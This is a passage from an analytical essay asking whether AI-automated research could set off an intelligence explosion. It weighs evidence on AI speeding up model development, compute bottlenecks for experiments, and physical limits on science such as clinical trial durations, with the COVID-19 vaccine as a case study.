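More importantly, the post considers only how intelligent the designer is, not how many designers there are. Suppose a test score rises by a fixed number of points each time software efficiency doubles, which is the kind of slow return Thorstad describes. In the first column of the table, the doublings come faster and faster, so the score accelerates too. Each extra point takes more research than the last, but the number of AI researchers grows quickly enough to do it. This reply fails if copies of the AI mostly repeat one another's work, or if some ability stops rising however efficient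 the software gets.

Thorstad's arguments offer less support for a long plateau at human level than they might seem to. He doubts that intelligence will grow by many orders of magnitude, but he grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. AI could pass the best human experts before slowing down for the reasons he gives, and so plateau above human level but perhaps well short of superintelligence.

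### What AI companies have seen so far

AI companies have already automated part of their AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also sorted its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted by the staff time each one takes. AI completed 1% of this work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company had not built an AI that designs its own successor without people, and might never do so.

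These shares are weak evidence about the speed of research, because researchers who can produce code easily may write a lot more of it, including code for ideas that fail. In an analysis of Anthropic's figures, Kwa considers the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would then at most double the output of a researcher who spent half the time on it, and removing 26% of the work would speed up research by a factor of at most 1.35.

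METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks there with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

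METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Globaia, summarising the same findings, reports that most of it comes from AI helping human researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This is consistent with AI doing only 26% of the work almost alone, which would not be enough to double the pace.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. The measure also covers well-specified tasks, the kind on which Reed would expect scores to rise. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration that came with reasoning models to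 April 2024, well before AI did much of the research.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI contributes to AI research. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. On 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, had been a major factor in the recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with speeding up the release schedule, which produced four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and said that people would continue to oversee the process.

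The two statements could both be true. AI can help with many steps, such as generating training data and finding bugs, without making the whole process much faster. A company can also release several versions of a model in quick succession without its best model improving any faster. But the safety report deserves more weight here because it was meant to assess acceleration, while an executive in an interview has reasons to talk up the company's progress. The report may have gone out of date quickly, though, if newer models help more.

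Even a confirmed doubling at Anthropic would not show that r is above 1. Better tools can raise the pace of research once and leave it there, or the gain can fade as the problems get harder. To rule these out, we would need to see progress keep accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. AI companies have kept adding both, so nobody has yet run that test.

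## Whether computing power for experiments holds back AI research

Most experiments in AI are training runs. To test a new way of mixing the training data, a researcher trains one model with the change and one without it, then compares their scores. The smallest runs need a single chip for a few hours, while a run close to the size of a company's best model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

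Experiments use most of the computing power that goes into AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

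A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among serving paying customers, running AI researchers and running experiments. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the choice between AI researchers and experiments to later work. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, a company could slow its research by giving too many of its chips to AI researchers.

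### Why a small test can mislead

Companies try most ideas on small models first, because small runs use little computing power. But some ideas work only on large models. One AI researcher interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that had tested the method only on very small models might have dropped it.

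Researchers can partly get round this by training a series of models, each perhaps ten times as large as the last, and extending the trend to sizes they have not tried. They can then identify early a design that does worse on small models but improves faster with size. The method helps less with an ability that small models lack, because there is no trend to extend. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small runs, and that more research could plausibly improve the technique. They call the evidence on whether computing power would hold back an intelligence explosion "mixed".

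### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for research at leading AI companies. They looked at how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff. If the relative price of computing halves and σ is 0.5, a company that minimizes its costs will use 1.4 times as much computing per employee, so computing's share of its spending falls. If σ is 1, it will use twice as much and the shares stay the same, and if σ is 2, it will use four times as much.

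Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages mostly from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of computing from chip rental prices. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so for every company and year they assumed that spending on it was a third of spending on computing for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

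Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that thinking and computing can easily substitute for each other.

The second model counts experiments instead of computing power. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the company's best model, so the number a company can run is its research computing divided by the computing used to train that model. The best models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if staff could not replace them. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically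 indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that research needs staff and experiments in fixed proportions.

The gap between the models remained when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or used only DeepMind's data, which has the best wage information. When they used only the years since 2020, the baseline estimate fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1.

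The fixed ratio of one third is a serious weakness, especially for the second model. Assuming that research computing is always a third of training computing means assuming that every company has run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. The ratio also seems hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect the results, since the method relies only on changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio has been steady.

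### How a shortage of experiments stops the loop

If σ is near zero, a company that replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AI ones gets no more research done unless it can also run more experiments. In the second model, better algorithms don't help either. They make each experiment more efficient, but they do the same for the best AI model, which raises the standard the experiments have to meet.

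The table compares two companies whose software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. In one, research effort grows with the AI workforce, as in the earlier case where r, the returns to research effort, was 1.39. In the other, limited computing power for experiments keeps research effort constant. Problems get harder at the same rate in both (β = 1.01).

| Doubling of efficiency | Effort grows with the AI workforce | Experiments hold effort fixed |
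|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 9 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 18 months |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 37 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 74 months |
| Total for all five | 14 months | about 12 years |

The second company could escape only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. If so, human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

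The loop can fade even at a σ of 1, where research has no ceiling. By their formula, it then avoids fading only if r times the weight of thinking in research exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of one third, an r of 1.39 becomes 0.46, and even the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 1.9, becomes about 0.6.

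### Davidson's case against a tight limit

These calculations hold the supply of experiments fixed. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought article on compute bottlenecks, thinks this is a serious mistake. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If the numbers of researchers and experiments grow together, it hardly matters how well one can replace the other.

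Davidson made this point in comments on an early version of Whitfill and Wu's work, and they largely accepted it. Whitfill worked out that when σ is below 1, the slower-growing input determines the pace of research. The loop can therefore still speed up if the returns to improving efficiency are high enough for both running AI researchers and running experiments. The two kinds of efficiency may not improve equally fast, since experiments mostly involve training, while running AI researchers only requires a finished model.

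The objection also applies to the baseline estimate, whose strong substitution depends on ignoring progress in algorithms. If better algorithms get more out of each chip, the real price of computing fell faster than chip rents did. When Whitfill assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper's appendix describes this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but σ is now below 1, which implies a ceiling on the pace of research. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, a σ of 0.89 puts that ceiling at roughly 300 times the original pace. Given the standard error, a σ of 1, which implies no ceiling, would fit almost as well.

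The correction leaves the second estimate unchanged, because better algorithms make experiments and the best model more efficient in the same proportion. Davidson replied that, instead of training more capable models, a company could hold its best model at one level of ability and reach that level with less and less computing, at least for a while, so experiments of matching size would need less computing too. A company would do something close to this during a human-level plateau. It could keep finding ways to run human-level AI with less computing, and would face the full shortage of experiments only when it tried to train something more capable. A shortage of computing power might therefore slow the research that would end a plateau more than the research that lets a company run more copies of its AI.

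Davidson also doubts that experiments need to be near the size of the best model. Over the past ten years, he argues, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it has not. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a σ of about 0.5, because the number of researchers rose over the same years and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

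A reader of Davidson's article made a related argument from history. Since 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet started the present boom, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold, but human research effort has grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Computing power per researcher has therefore risen at least 10,000-fold. If computing power and researchers were poor substitutes, a shortage of researchers should have made most of the new chips nearly useless, yet companies still want more of them. Davidson agreed, but thought the argument weaker if research is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

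He also expects AI researchers to get more out of each experiment. They could choose better ideas, design more informative tests and stop unpromising runs early. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight human AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This would matter most if AI plateaued at the level of the best researchers.

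Some improvements need little computing to test, such as better instructions for a model or faster code for the chips. Davidson thinks one good route of this kind might be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that some of these improvements are limited. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its possible speed, for example, can at most become twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where testing needs little computing. This could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when further progress depends on questions that take a lot of computing to test, such as the choice of a model's basic design.

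Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. A shortage of compute would then do little to slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but might stop the later ones. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. Elsewhere he suggests that returns could be lower once hardware stops growing, because each increase in computing scale may have made new easy discoveries possible, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of them. Whitfill adds that σ might fall over time, in which case progress could accelerate for a while and then peter out.

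### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies and asked them to imagine that AI had fully automated their company. In this scenario, 30 digital copies replaced each employee. Each copy was as skilled as the original and thought 30 times as fast, so together they did 900 times as much thinking. The copies ran on their own chips, and the computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

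Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Their estimates of the overall pace ranged from about 2 to 20 times as fast, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

| Researcher | Progress that AI would compress | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years into 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years into 18 months | 3.3 times |
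| 3 | 60 years into 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years into 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years into 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 times |

We can translate these guesses into values of σ. If thinking and experiments have equal weight in the constant-elasticity function, 900 times as much thinking makes research about twice as fast at a σ of 0.5, ten times as fast at 0.83, twenty times at 0.93 and thirty times at 1. All five estimates therefore imply a σ below 1, and several are below Davidson's range. The translation is rough, because the researchers may also have allowed for copies getting in one another's way.

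The researchers disagreed most about small experiments. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project tenfold, but Researcher 1 expected a gain of only 5%. They agreed more that small experiments are slow today because people take so long to write the code. AI could remove that delay almost entirely. Large experiments would gain less, because researchers have usually already found the bugs in smaller runs.

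The sample is only five people, whom Forethought found through its own contacts. Forethought thinks they are more representative of researchers who expect fast progress than of the field as a whole. They also spoke before the first reasoning models appeared, so they had seen much less of what AI can do in research.

### Waiting for training runs

A company with plenty of chips still has to wait for each training run to finish. Extra chips shorten a run only up to a point, because each step of training starts from the result of the last. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed a three-month run and had to build on the one before, a company could train at most four generations a year, or 40 in a decade.

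If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can cut the wait for a model like its present one from 90 days to 45, or spend the full 90 days training a more capable one. Companies trying to get past human level would have good reason to choose the longer run. Meanwhile, they could keep improving a finished model with further training and better software. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much these waits would slow progress.

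Davidson accepts that the need for computing power to run experiments would still place some limit on research. The history of computing power per researcher is evidence of how well thinking can replace chips, but it is little help in estimating how many experiments can be run one after another in a year.

### What would settle the question

AI companies already hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how this division has changed. No public data exist on the cost of running AI researchers. A record of experiments by size and purpose would show whether useful experiments get larger as the best models do. To measure how fast algorithms are improving, outsiders also need to know how much computing power went into training recent models. Chan and colleagues suggest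 that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures.

Even with spending data, it would be unclear why companies chose as they did. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, which could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. A company could test whether small experiments are enough by developing improvements using only small runs and then trying them all at full size, but it would have to be able to afford a frontier training run.

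Cunningham and colleagues calculate from current data that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think this figure is rising. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

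### Why the supply of chips decides how long it lasts

Even a strict limit would not keep AI at human level if companies kept buying chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose σ is zero, so extra thinking is useless by itself, but extra chips allow proportionately more experiments. Suppose also that r is 1 and that software efficiency initially grows as fast as the chip supply does now. The table shows how much effective compute would rise over ten years, and how long the same rise would take at today's pace.

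| Yearly growth in chips | Gain in effective compute over ten years | Time needed at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 times | 1.1 years |
| 1.1 times | 54 times | 1.7 years |
| 1.5 times | about 9,700 times | 3.8 years |
| 3.3 times | about 23 billion times | 10 years |

In the last row, the shortage of experiments prevents an explosion, but AI still advances at today's pace, fast enough to pass through human level in a few years. With no new chips, AI makes little more than a year's worth of progress in a decade, and a ten-year plateau becomes quite plausible.

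A company without enough computing power for its experiments would also try hard to get more chips. One of the researchers in Forethought's interviews expected companies to use some of their AI workers to earn money for chips, and others thought AI would help design better ones. New chip factories take years to build, so a shortage could last for a while despite strong demand. It could last a decade only if something kept supply growing slowly, such as a collapse in investment or a treaty that limited chip production.

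## Why some experiments cannot be hurried

Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents dementia have to wait for people to grow old. Spending more money doesn't shorten that wait, whereas an AI company that runs short of computing power for its experiments can buy more chips. If waits like this are common, much of technology could still advance slowly even if human-level AI provided many more capable scientists.

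The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this argument in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some proteins by email, and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly argued that nobody could learn how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Getting that data requires experiments, which take as long as living things take to respond. Similarly, he wrote, physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than nature, he added, but checking them against the real thing still takes calendar time.

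This is a good argument against expecting discoveries overnight, but a weaker one against expecting rapid progress over ten years, and Kelly himself hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly. He also treats all slow experiments alike, although some are slow because natural processes take time and others because of tight budgets or cautious rules.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that the physical world will hold AI back but still expects very fast progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Each copy would be near the top of the human-level range or a little above it. He asks what would limit research once intelligence was so plentiful.

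He lists five limits. Things in the outside world, such as cells, animals and machines, take time to respond. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone rule out some experiments and slow down others. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

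Amodei guesses that biology would advance about ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent if part of the delay is fixed, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 years in one. Each experiment takes a certain time, and researchers have to revise and repeat it some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. If every new treatment needs ten rounds of testing and each round takes three months, no treatment can arrive in less than two and a half years. But a thousand treatments could arrive soon after that if laboratories developed them side by side.

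AI has advanced a lot since 2024, but Amodei still says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the physical world's response time may limit it.

### Waiting for living things

Amodei writes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and studies of long-term human health can take decades. Research on ageing is especially slow. In the late 1980s, two American teams began testing whether rhesus monkeys live longer if they eat less. The University of Wisconsin team reported in 2009 that its underfed monkeys had fewer deaths from age-related disease. The National Institute on Aging reported in 2012 that its underfed monkeys lived no longer than the others. The teams had fed their animals different diets, which may explain the disagreement, but a new experiment to settle it could take another twenty years or more.

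This limit is physical. A larger budget would have paid for more monkeys, and so given a more precise answer, but the monkeys would have aged at the same speed. Better analysis would not have saved much time either, because most of the wait came before there were any data to analyse.

### When each test depends on the last

A slow experiment delays research much more if the choice of the next experiment depends on its result. The table shows how many such experiments could be run one after another in a ten-year plateau if AI analysed each result and planned the next experiment instantly.

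| Kind of test | Time for one round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 2 weeks | 260 |
| Short animal experiment | 3 months | 40 |
| Vaccine trial as quick as Moderna's main COVID-19 trial | 16 weeks | 32 |
| Mouse study that lasts whole lifetimes | 3 years | 3 |
| Human study with four years of follow-up | 4 years | 2 |

With 260 rounds, researchers can make many mistakes and correct them. With two or three, they have to be nearly right from the start.

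Laboratories can sometimes shorten a chain of tests by running more of them at once, but the cost rises steeply. The recipe for a new material might involve six choices, each with ten options. Researchers who settle one choice per round need 60 tests over six rounds. If they settle two at a time, they have to try all 100 combinations in each round, which takes 300 tests over three rounds. Trying every recipe at once takes one round and a million tests. At $100 a test, the cost rises from $6,000 to $30,000 to $100 million. Spending more can save some time, but only if the researchers can list the options in advance. When a result leads them to a question nobody had thought of, they have to start another round.

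How much this slows science depends on how long the chains are. Amodei thinks many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He also thinks people often miss discoveries they could already make. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They spent some of those years on experiments to find out how the system works, so better thinking would have removed only part of the delay.

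### Machines that take years to build

Some experiments take only moments to run but need equipment that takes years to build. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider, its largest particle accelerator, in 1994 and first sent protons round it in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection wrecked part of the machine, and physicists had to wait more than a year to try again. The collider cost several billion dollars, so the world has only one, and thousands of physicists share it.

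Fusion research is slower still. Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. In 2024, its managers proposed a new schedule that added about €5 billion to the cost. Research would begin in 2034, and in 2039 the reactor would first run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel used in most designs for fusion power stations. Chip factories go up faster because companies have built many of them. The chipmaker TSMC started building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached mass production in late 2024. It initially budgeted $12 billion for the site.

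These waits depend mainly on money and organisation. Pouring concrete and cooling magnets take some minimum time, but a large share of the years was spent on design, negotiation, contracts and repairs. AI could shorten much of that work, and a richer society could build several machines at once. However, a ten-year plateau is long enough for only one or two generations of such machines unless people learn to build them much faster.

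*AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) argues that biology lacks instruments for some of its most important experiments, which is a worse problem than slow experiments. A biologist can make three or four proteins glow and watch them in a living cell, or she can measure the activity of thousands of genes by breaking the cell open and waiting several days for the results. Nobody can follow thousands of variables from moment to moment in a living cell.

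Plesa illustrates what a new instrument can do with the voltage clamp, which measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and holds it at a chosen level. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to work out equations, published in 1952, that still predict nerve impulses. The instrument Plesa wants does not exist yet, but he cites no physical law that rules it out, so its absence may be a temporary limit that better thinking could help remove.

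### Rules for testing on people

Regulation, as well as biology, limits how quickly human trials can proceed. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug or vaccine on people first sends its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The first phase of trials usually tests safety on fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. The second involves up to several hundred people, and the third may involve thousands.

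The gaps between trial phases can be long. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the US programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines, describes a company that might normally spend six months reviewing its second-phase data before starting the third phase, but took three weeks during the pandemic. Nearly all of the usual delay was therefore institutional.

Other rules follow biology more closely. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020), written by two FDA officials, explains that the agency generally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine. For emergency use against COVID-19, it asked companies to follow at least half of the vaccinated volunteers for two months after their last dose. Side effects that a vaccine could plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks. Biology thus accounts for about six weeks of the usual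 wait, and the other four and a half months provide extra certainty. A society could decide to accept less certainty, but some people might be harmed.

### How many people a trial needs

People differ so much from one another that a small trial can easily miss a weak effect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a formula simple enough to memorise for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

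n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points and the standard deviation is 15 points, d is 0.2. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when the drug does nothing.

The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is s√(2/n), where s is the standard deviation. To meet both conditions, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the 5% condition plus 0.84 for the 80% one. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² / d², or about 15.7/d². The CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* uses a version that adds two people to each group, which matters only for very small trials.

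The next table applies Lehr's formula to a trial that recruits 100 people a month and measures the outcome two years after each person joins.

| Effect (d) | People in each group | Time to recruit both groups | Length of the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 32 months | 56 months |
| 0.2 | 400 | 8 months | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 64 | 1.3 months | 25.3 months |
| 0.8 | 25 | 0.5 months | 24.5 months |

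A drug that works four times as well needs a sixteenth as many people in its trial. Raising the effect from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the number from 800 to 50. That saves a lot of money but shortens the trial by less than a quarter, because the two-year wait remains.

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. He notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm. If AI designed much better drugs, trials would be smaller and regulators could decide more easily. A very effective drug might also show its benefit before the trial's planned end, but only if the disease progresses quickly enough for a difference to appear.

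Small trials also usually miss rare side effects, a problem that better drugs do not remove. Even Moderna's main COVID-19 trial, in which about 15,000 people received the vaccine, was too small to reliably detect some of them. After the vaccine came into general use, US health officials found about 2.5 severe allergic reactions per million doses, according to GAO. At that rate, the roughly 30,000 doses given in the trial had only about a 7% chance of causing at least one.

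### Where the time went for a COVID-19 vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines are a good test of Kelly's argument, because governments spent heavily to remove every delay they could. A vaccine normally takes several years to develop and can cost up to $500 million, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in the United States.

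Gigafact, a fact-checking organisation, gives the dates up to the first human dose. *A Scoping Insight on Potential Prophylactics, Vaccines and Therapeutic Weaponry* gives the dates of the main trial, and *Shooting at a Moving Target* gives the date of authorisation.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | What mainly set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | Thinking |
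| Making the first batch for trials | 13 January to 7 February | 25 | Physical production |
| Preparing for the first human dose | 7 February to 16 March | 38 | Institutions |
| Early trials, until the main trial began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Biology and institutions |
| Main trial, until the first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 | Biology |
| Authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 | Institutions |

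Designing the vaccine took less than 1% of the development time, and human trials took 72%. The vaccine would have arrived two days earlier if an AI had designed it instantly.

But the vaccine needed much more thinking than the two days suggest. Researchers had already studied MERS, a related coronavirus, and found two small changes that hold its spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. They made the same changes to the new virus's protein within a day of seeing its sequence. Using mRNA also saved time. Making a protein vaccine for trials typically takes more than a year, because producers first have to develop cells that make the protein. Years of earlier research had removed this delay, which once seemed biologically unavoidable, by making it possible to produce an mRNA vaccine in weeks.

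Manufacturing added little to the time before authorisation because companies made doses while the trials were still running. They would have had to discard those doses if the trials had failed, so the government took on much of the financial risk. By the end of 2020, it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Even so, GAO found that companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of what they owed by the end of March. The funding could not immediately provide more factories and trained workers. Most existing vaccine factories were already busy, trained staff were scarce, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

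Money did more to speed up the main trial. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that, by the time of the analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had developed COVID-19, so the vaccine had prevented 94% of cases. The trial needed 30,420 volunteers because fewer than 1 in 150 fell ill in that time. With a tenth as many volunteers and the same infection rate, it would have taken roughly ten times as long to see as many cases. A larger trial can shorten the wait for a rare event, but it cannot make a slow effect appear sooner. High infection rates, which no company can control, also sped up this trial.

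### How much faster it could have been

By a rough estimate, biology and production required about 156 of the 342 days. The first batch took 25 days. An early trial takes six weeks, with four weeks between the two doses and two more for the immune system to respond. The main trial needs another four weeks between doses and then two months of follow-up. With instant decisions, instant recruitment and unlimited money, the vaccine might therefore have arrived about 2.2 times as fast. Overlapping the trials further would have saved more time, but at greater risk to the volunteers.

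Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine, which is roughly the time from Moderna's first human dose to its authorisation. But the main trial alone needed a month between doses and the two months of follow-up that the FDA required. Approval in two months would therefore have required the FDA to accept less evidence or a different kind of trial, such as one that deliberately infects volunteers. Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the two-month follow-up "could destroy the scientific credibility of the decision". The decision to wait was partly a judgement about risk and public trust, which more intelligence alone would not settle.

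The time needed to develop a vaccine fell from several years to eleven months even though human immune systems worked no faster, so much of the usual delay must be financial or institutional. Human-level AI could shorten that delay by preparing applications, reviewing data and finding volunteers, if regulators allow it.

A vaccine against a fast-spreading infection is close to the best case for a quick trial, because the vaccine works within weeks and many people soon encounter the virus. Krause and Gruber note that trials of shingles vaccines followed people for a median of 1.3 to 3.9 years. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia might need ten years of follow-up, plus two years for recruitment, analysis and approval. Removing those two years would make the whole process only 1.2 times as fast, and the first result would still arrive only at the end of a ten-year plateau.

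## How reasoning, simulation and automated laboratories can loosen the limit

Better thinking can reduce how often researchers have to wait for cells or patients to respond, though it cannot make them respond sooner. Calculation can replace some experiments, and robots can run many more of the rest. Some of these methods save time and others save equipment and materials, but saving one can mean using more of the other.

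### Choosing better tests

Suppose researchers know that exactly one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses is true. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If each test instead rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, about ten tests are enough, because ten halvings narrow 1,024 possibilities to one. If each test is a cell culture that takes two weeks, the first method takes about 19 years and the second about 20 weeks.

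| Method | Rounds | Tests | Time at two weeks a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis at a time | about 500 | about 500 | 19 years |
| Every hypothesis at once | 1 | 1,000 | 2 weeks |
| Halving, one test after another | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| Halving, all tests at once | 1 | 10 | 2 weeks |

Testing every hypothesis at once is ten times as fast as running a series of tests that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, but it takes a hundred times as many cultures. A well-funded laboratory that needs results quickly might prefer to test them all at once, while a laboratory with one expensive instrument would have to choose its tests carefully.

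Researchers can save both time and cultures if they can plan all ten halving tests in advance. They label each hypothesis with a ten-digit binary number. The first test shows whether the first digit of the true hypothesis's number is a one, the second test does the same for the second digit, and so on. Together, the ten results give the full number and so identify the true hypothesis.

This only works when one experiment can test hundreds of hypotheses at once. A chemist can mix 500 compounds in one tube and see whether any of them kills a bacterium, though the compounds may interfere with one another. Nobody knows how to test 500 theories of ageing on one group of mice. Errors also mean more tests. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, a halving test provides only about half as much information, and the researchers need at least 19 tests instead of ten.

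Machines have been choosing experiments this way for two decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam started with competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, carried them out and revised the probability of each hypothesis. According to an OECD account, such robots also consider time and money when choosing experiments.

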